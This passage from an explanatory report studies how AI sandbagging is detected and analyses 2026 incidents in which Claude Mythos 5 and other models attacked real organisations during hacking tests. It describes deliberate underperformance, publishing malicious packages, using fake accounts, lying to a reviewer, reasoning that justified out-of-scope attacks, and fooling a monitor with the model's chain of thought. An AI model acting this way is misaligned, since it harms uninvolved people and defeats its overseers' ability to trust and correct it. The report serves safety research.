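In simulations, the test was almost perfect with a limit of 500 but almost useless with a limit of 100 and 100 further steps. In the second case, the capable agent had to act harmlessly nearly all the time, so its scores looked like those of the incompetent one (a case of pooling). A strict safety limit can therefore make it harder to tell whether a model is safe or only careful. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the limit is or how much freedom it would have afterwards.

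These results come from simulations in which the observer knew exactly how each kind of agent would behave. A real model could be incompetent in many ways, and an observer who considered only one of them might mistake another for deceit. The simulated agent also did not know about the statistical test.

### An auditing game with real models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people could detect working language models that had been trained to underperform. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse than they could on certain tests. It kept a way to restore their full performance, which proved that they still had the ability. The other three had no such training. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many of the five were underperforming.

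In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours between them. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used probes meant to detect deception. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model holding back.

| Model | Was it holding back? | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
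| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the auditors were right only about Oak. They suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar. Yew, which they suspected most, behaved just like a harmless model they had been given for comparison. After phase two, they were right about Cedar and Maple but no longer suspected Oak enough. A determined developer can therefore defeat current methods of detection.

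False alarms matter as much as missed cases. The auditors suspected four models in phase one, but only one was holding back. A developer who acted on such suspicions would waste time on honest models and might soon stop listening to the auditors, just as Israeli analysts discounted mobilisations after several had not led to war. However, the game included only five models, so it cannot show how often false alarms would occur elsewhere.

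The probes did somewhat better than reading and prompting. They pointed to deception by Cedar on many tests, but they also gave false alarms, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. When the researchers looked again after the game, knowing the answers, several other methods that use a model's internal activity seemed promising. This is weaker evidence than success during the game, because the researchers could try methods until one gave the right result.

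The auditors' most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer to a question from the test and then give it the test again. One example can hardly teach a model a whole subject, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the one test where Oak was holding back, but in the researchers' later analysis it restored the full performance of both Cedar and Oak. Neither training on a different test nor training the models not to refuse requests worked reliably.

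The same training also produced false alarms, because honest models sometimes improved after it. They may have had an ability they were not using well, like the models that measured each block only once. An improvement therefore shows that the first score was too low, but not that the model was hiding anything.

A developer who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs only its best score, whatever the reason for an earlier low one, so Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on examples from the test itself. Deciding whether to trust the model also requires knowing the reason. The game is less useful for finding it, because the models had learned to underperform directly and did not reason about it in their chains of thought. A model that decided for itself to hold back might reveal its plan there, or it might resist the training that worked on Cedar and Oak.

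## What did an AI model that attacked real systems believe it was doing?

In 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, attacked real organisations and a real software developer during tests of its hacking ability. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly wrote that these targets were part of a simulation. It may have believed this and been badly mistaken, or it may not have believed it or not cared whether it was true, in which case it was willing to harm strangers to finish a task. Researchers reran the model, questioned it and examined its internal activity, but could not fully determine which explanation was correct.

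### The two sets of tests

Both sets used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. An outside company built the first set. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of the systems leaked its access credentials, which the model used to get into a real company's database.

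The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the second set in July and deliberately gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to the project of a developer uninvolved in the exercise, then used fake accounts to press for approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

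The model also deceived people in this run. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, the model called the problems an honest mistake, appeared to fix them, and tried to add malicious code again. This does not show that the model thought the reviewer was a real person, because a model that took the reviewer for a character in the exercise would have told the same lie.

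### Why Anthropic withdrew its first reading

Anthropic announced the first set of incidents on 30 July and called them closer to operational failures. It said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs when its only evidence was the model's own statements about them. It had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. AISI was more cautious in its first report, on 4 August, which said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

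In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 noted at one point that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups seemed real, a sign that it was on the real internet. In its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on outsiders and not okay, then decided that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

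An observer can also come to believe a chain of thought like this. Anthropic later tested one of its automated monitors, an AI model that checks records for dangerous behaviour, on the PyPI run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When researchers removed the chain of thought but kept the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

### Four methods and their weaknesses

For its second assessment, Anthropic combined four methods.

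| Method | What the researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Compare the model's stated reasons with its actions | Models do not write down everything that affects their choices |
| Follow-up questions | Stop the record at some point and ask the model about its situation | The wording of a question can change the answer |
| Resampling | Edit the evidence in the record and rerun the model from there | The edits may look unnatural, and the record still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which it may simply continue |
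| Examining internal activity | Use tools that translate the model's internal activity into words | One tool can make things up, and the other gives only single words |

The first two methods work only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. The other two do not rely on the model's account, but their results vary with how researchers set them up. Anthropic trusts the first two more because researchers have more experience interpreting them. AI models classified most of the results, so a difference between two versions of an experiment is more reliable than any single percentage.

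### The same evidence, judged twice

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Researchers showed each output the model had received during the PyPI run, without the rest of the record, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described new evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether it was real 27% of the time.

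The model could therefore recognise most of the evidence that the systems were real. The comparison probably overstates its bias, because the fresh copies had to answer the question and had not read the instructions saying there was no internet access. A reasonable player would give those instructions a lot of weight at first. But even if the player starts out 99% confident that the internet is simulated, ten independent outputs, each twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, would raise the probability that it is real to about 91%.

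The model could avoid this conclusion by supposing that somebody had built a complete replica of the internet. A perfect replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet, so no single output could count against that supposition, just as nothing Egypt did along the Suez Canal could disprove the Israeli "conception". But hardly anyone would build a perfect replica for a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

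As evidence accumulated that the internet was real, the model's answers to follow-up questions also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. About 88% of its answers acknowledged this around its 70th action, shortly after it had decided to publish the package. The figure fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th.

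Two smaller differences suggest that the answers depended on more than the evidence. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. It acknowledged possible harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), though a difference this small could be due to chance.

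When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back its actions. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

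### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

Resampling tests whether a stated belief affects what the model does. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from two early points in the PyPI run, one while it was still exploring and one just before it committed to publishing the package. The researchers edited the preceding outputs to make the internet look more clearly real or more clearly fake, for example by changing details of security certificates.

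At the second point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and stronger evidence of reality raised this to 88%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, whether the evidence was unedited or edited to seem more real or more fake. At the earlier point, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, again with no significant difference between the versions. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real PyPI or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

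In reruns where the researchers added a line saying that the server was live on the public internet and was not an imitation, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead, which suggests that it was still trying to carry out the plan but would not attack a target it could no longer call fake.

The researchers also tested how long the model would follow an instruction. They inserted a message telling it to interact only with systems named in its task, and varied how many turns it took before they checked whether it stopped.

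| Model turns since the reminder | Share of reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity overrides the instruction. The same thing happened with the other two models Anthropic studied closely. But any instruction might lose some of its influence as newer text follows it, so the experiment does not show that harmful activity weakens an instruction more than harmless activity would. Rerunning the model with three turns of harmless work after the reminder would help to test this.

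### What the internal activity adds

If Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation, its internal activity might show signs of this. Anthropic looked for them with two tools. One measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated and at 8.2% in similar comparison sentences.

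The other tool writes a short description of the activity in ordinary language. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated during 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text did. Among the model's answers to follow-up questions in which it claimed to be doing no harm, the tool described only 4% as rationalisations. In those cases the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

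Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves, but they agree with the answers to follow-up questions. Together, the results and answers suggest that the model was less certain than it claimed. The researchers found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning.

### Editing the model's notes

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the attack on the developer at AISI. During a long task, the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, which serves as the model's notes. The researchers produced such notes for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and removed words like "personas" that described real people as fake.

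They then made up to 16 edits to the notes. Some made it clearer that the developer was a real person whose account was older than the exercise. Others stated that the developer was outside the authorised targets, or that the attack would have consequences for real people. With each version of the notes, they did two things:

1. They let a copy of the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the responses so that nothing reached the internet.
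2. They asked a copy direct questions about the developer and the scope of the exercise.

After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the copies that resumed the task kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", three of 25 copies still continued.

According to one of the edits, nothing in the exercise used the developer's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. An agent that cared only about winning should then have abandoned the attack. But the edited notes still listed it among the next steps, so the model was given both a plan to attack and reasons to abandon that plan. "Carrying on" also included preparing an attack that the model had not yet tried.

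Six of the seven models in the comparison showed a gap between answers and actions. They often attacked with notes that led them to say, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The six were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers instead asked simply whether the developer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

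The answer also came from a different copy of the model than the one that attacked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In many of the rest, the model may never have considered the question that the separate copy answered correctly. Raising the question doesn't always make a model stop, though. Mythos 5 usually continued after Anthropic's researchers confronted it.

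Järviniemi and colleagues also examined models' reasons for thinking the developer was fake. They listed 15 kinds of reason they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. In 90% of its answers, it inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Real programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it is no evidence either way. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the surroundings must be fake because the date was 2026, although that was the correct year.

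Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was fake. Carelessness alone should also have produced some mistakes in the other direction. But the researchers knew the developer was real, which may have made it easier for them to notice bad arguments for the wrong answer. Another result depends less on their list of invalid reasons. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the developer was fake, but an AI model that reviewed the evidence found that it supported this view in only one of 25 runs and pointed the other way in 18.

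### The research model that stood down

Anthropic's first set of tests also involved an unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. When its assigned target shut down, the model went looking for it and reached the real internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, but concluded that they were a sealed replica. It broke into another company's system, then recognised the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped.

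Anthropic reran this run from the moment the model recognised a real victim and let it take up to ten more actions. The model stood down in only 5.5% of the reruns, so an observer who saw only the original run might wrongly conclude that it would reliably stop once it recognised a real victim. It never stood down when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always did when they inserted a sentence into its chain of thought saying that the company was real.

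A model that rarely stops within ten actions might still stop eventually. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). But if a model that has decided to carry on tends to stick to that decision, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

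The research model misread evidence in the same way as Mythos 5, though less severely. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from its period of testing to be real, while the model itself had judged 31% to be. When asked about this afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and said the internet was real.

The model behaved quite differently when the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every time, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. It had evidently been able to stop, and much of its persistence came from having a task that it could not finish and had no acceptable way to abandon.

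An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tested in January, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit the task eight times, but the command for quitting did not work, and it ended up attacking an outside system. Someone who saw only the attack would probably have thought the model was determined to win.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it found and attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time that it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read information. An explicit ban from its operator cut the share to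 zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission, so an experiment that varied only the evidence that the company was real would have made it look indifferent to evidence.

### Which explanation fits Mythos 5?

The most innocent explanation is sincere error. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation will often be right. A sincere mistake could even explain why stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote without changing what it did. Suppose it goes ahead whenever

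gain from finishing the task > chance that the target is real × weight it gives to the harm.

If the model's gain from attacking is 10 and the weight it gives to harming a real target is 200, it attacks as long as it thinks the chance that the target is real is below 5%. If new evidence raised its estimate from 1% to 4%, it might write that the target may be real, but it would still attack. With a weight of only 12, it would attack until it was 83% sure that the target was real. An observer who sees only the model's choices therefore can't tell whether it thought the target was unlikely to be real or cared little about the harm.

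The rest of the evidence does not fit well with the model sincerely believing it was in a simulation. Its doubts about being in one faded as the evidence against it grew. In AISI's experiments, the model attacked even when it had notes that stated the truth, and copies of the model drew the right conclusion from those notes.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaged in *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion depends partly on what would be convenient. Here, the convenient conclusion was the one that let the model finish its task in an apparently acceptable way. This would explain why its bad arguments favoured a simulation, and why it lowered its estimate from 5% when asked to justify itself. It also fits the behaviour of the research model, which stopped looking for targets when it no longer had to finish. Motivated reasoning need not be deliberate, since a person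 can sincerely believe something they would have doubted if it had been less useful.

The model may not have cared whether its targets were real. Five times, it responded to signs that they were real by noting that its next step would work either way. It was not considering a harmful action at any of those times, so it may have been commenting only on method. Complete indifference also doesn't fit well with the reruns in which a plain statement or a fresh reminder stopped the model. Partial indifference, which Anthropic calls recklessness, is more plausible, because a model that gave serious weight to harming its targets would have tried to find out whether they were real.

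Momentum would explain why the model found it harder to stop as it went on. XenoSpectrum reports a similar pattern in the AISI case, where recognising harm early reduced attacks but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Momentum does not explain why the model chose the plan. It may also overlap with motivated reasoning, because each step gives the model another reason to conclude that the earlier ones were acceptable.

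The last explanation concerns training. Developers train models both to answer questions well and to complete long tasks, and good conduct learned in one setting may not transfer to the other. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be why Mythos 5 could say that an attack was wrong and carry it out anyway. They also suspect that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion helps to complete the task. They had too little information about the training to test either idea. Anthropic, which had that information, found milder kinds of biased reasoning in training. These did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

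The evidence best supports the view that a strong drive to finish the task biased how the model interpreted what it saw, and that its earlier steps made it harder to reconsider. It is less clear how strongly the model believed its conclusion, and this may have changed during the run. There is little sign that it wanted to hurt anyone. It acted in much the same way when the evidence pointed to a simulation, so by the counterfactual test for intention, harm to real people was at most a side effect.

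### Did newer models improve, or did they recognise the test?

To see how common this behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise began with notes describing failed attempts to solve it by permitted means. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its chain of thought for not trying when it did not.

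| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

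GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 may have been unable to carry out the attack, while Opus 5.5 usually wrote that it should not. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might attack more often. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better. Such results can mislead in two ways. A model that realises its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test can make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. The other problem is *evaluation awareness*, where a model realises its conduct is being tested and may behave better than usual, which can make it look safer than it is.

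Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether those models have better aims or are better at recognising a test. Even if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, an observer learns little about what it would do when it doesn't.

Anthropic also reports an improvement in its own simulated version of the exercise, where Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were fake. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do serious harm when they did. The second difference is some evidence of better conduct, but it doesn't rule out evaluation awareness, because a model can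 know that its surroundings are fake and also suspect that somebody is judging its behaviour.

The strongest evidence for a real improvement comes from changing the training. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through its training and gave it more practice at respecting limits, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the partly trained model that both came from. Anthropic had left an early form of this practice out of the released version, partly because it seemed to make the model lazy and employees found the alternative more usable, but it now considers that decision a mistake.

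The experiment shows that training can reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests. But the training might also have taught the model to recognise situations designed to tempt it, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would improve elsewhere. A better comparison would use situations that neither version of the model identifies as a possible test, but these are becoming harder to create as models get better at spotting tests.

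METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also investigating. Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it. AISI was still sharing its records with METR for a separate review when Järviniemi and colleagues published their results on 23 October, so their report contains no findings from that review. Access to Anthropic's employees could help METR test the explanation about how training shaped the model's behaviour, which AISI could not test.
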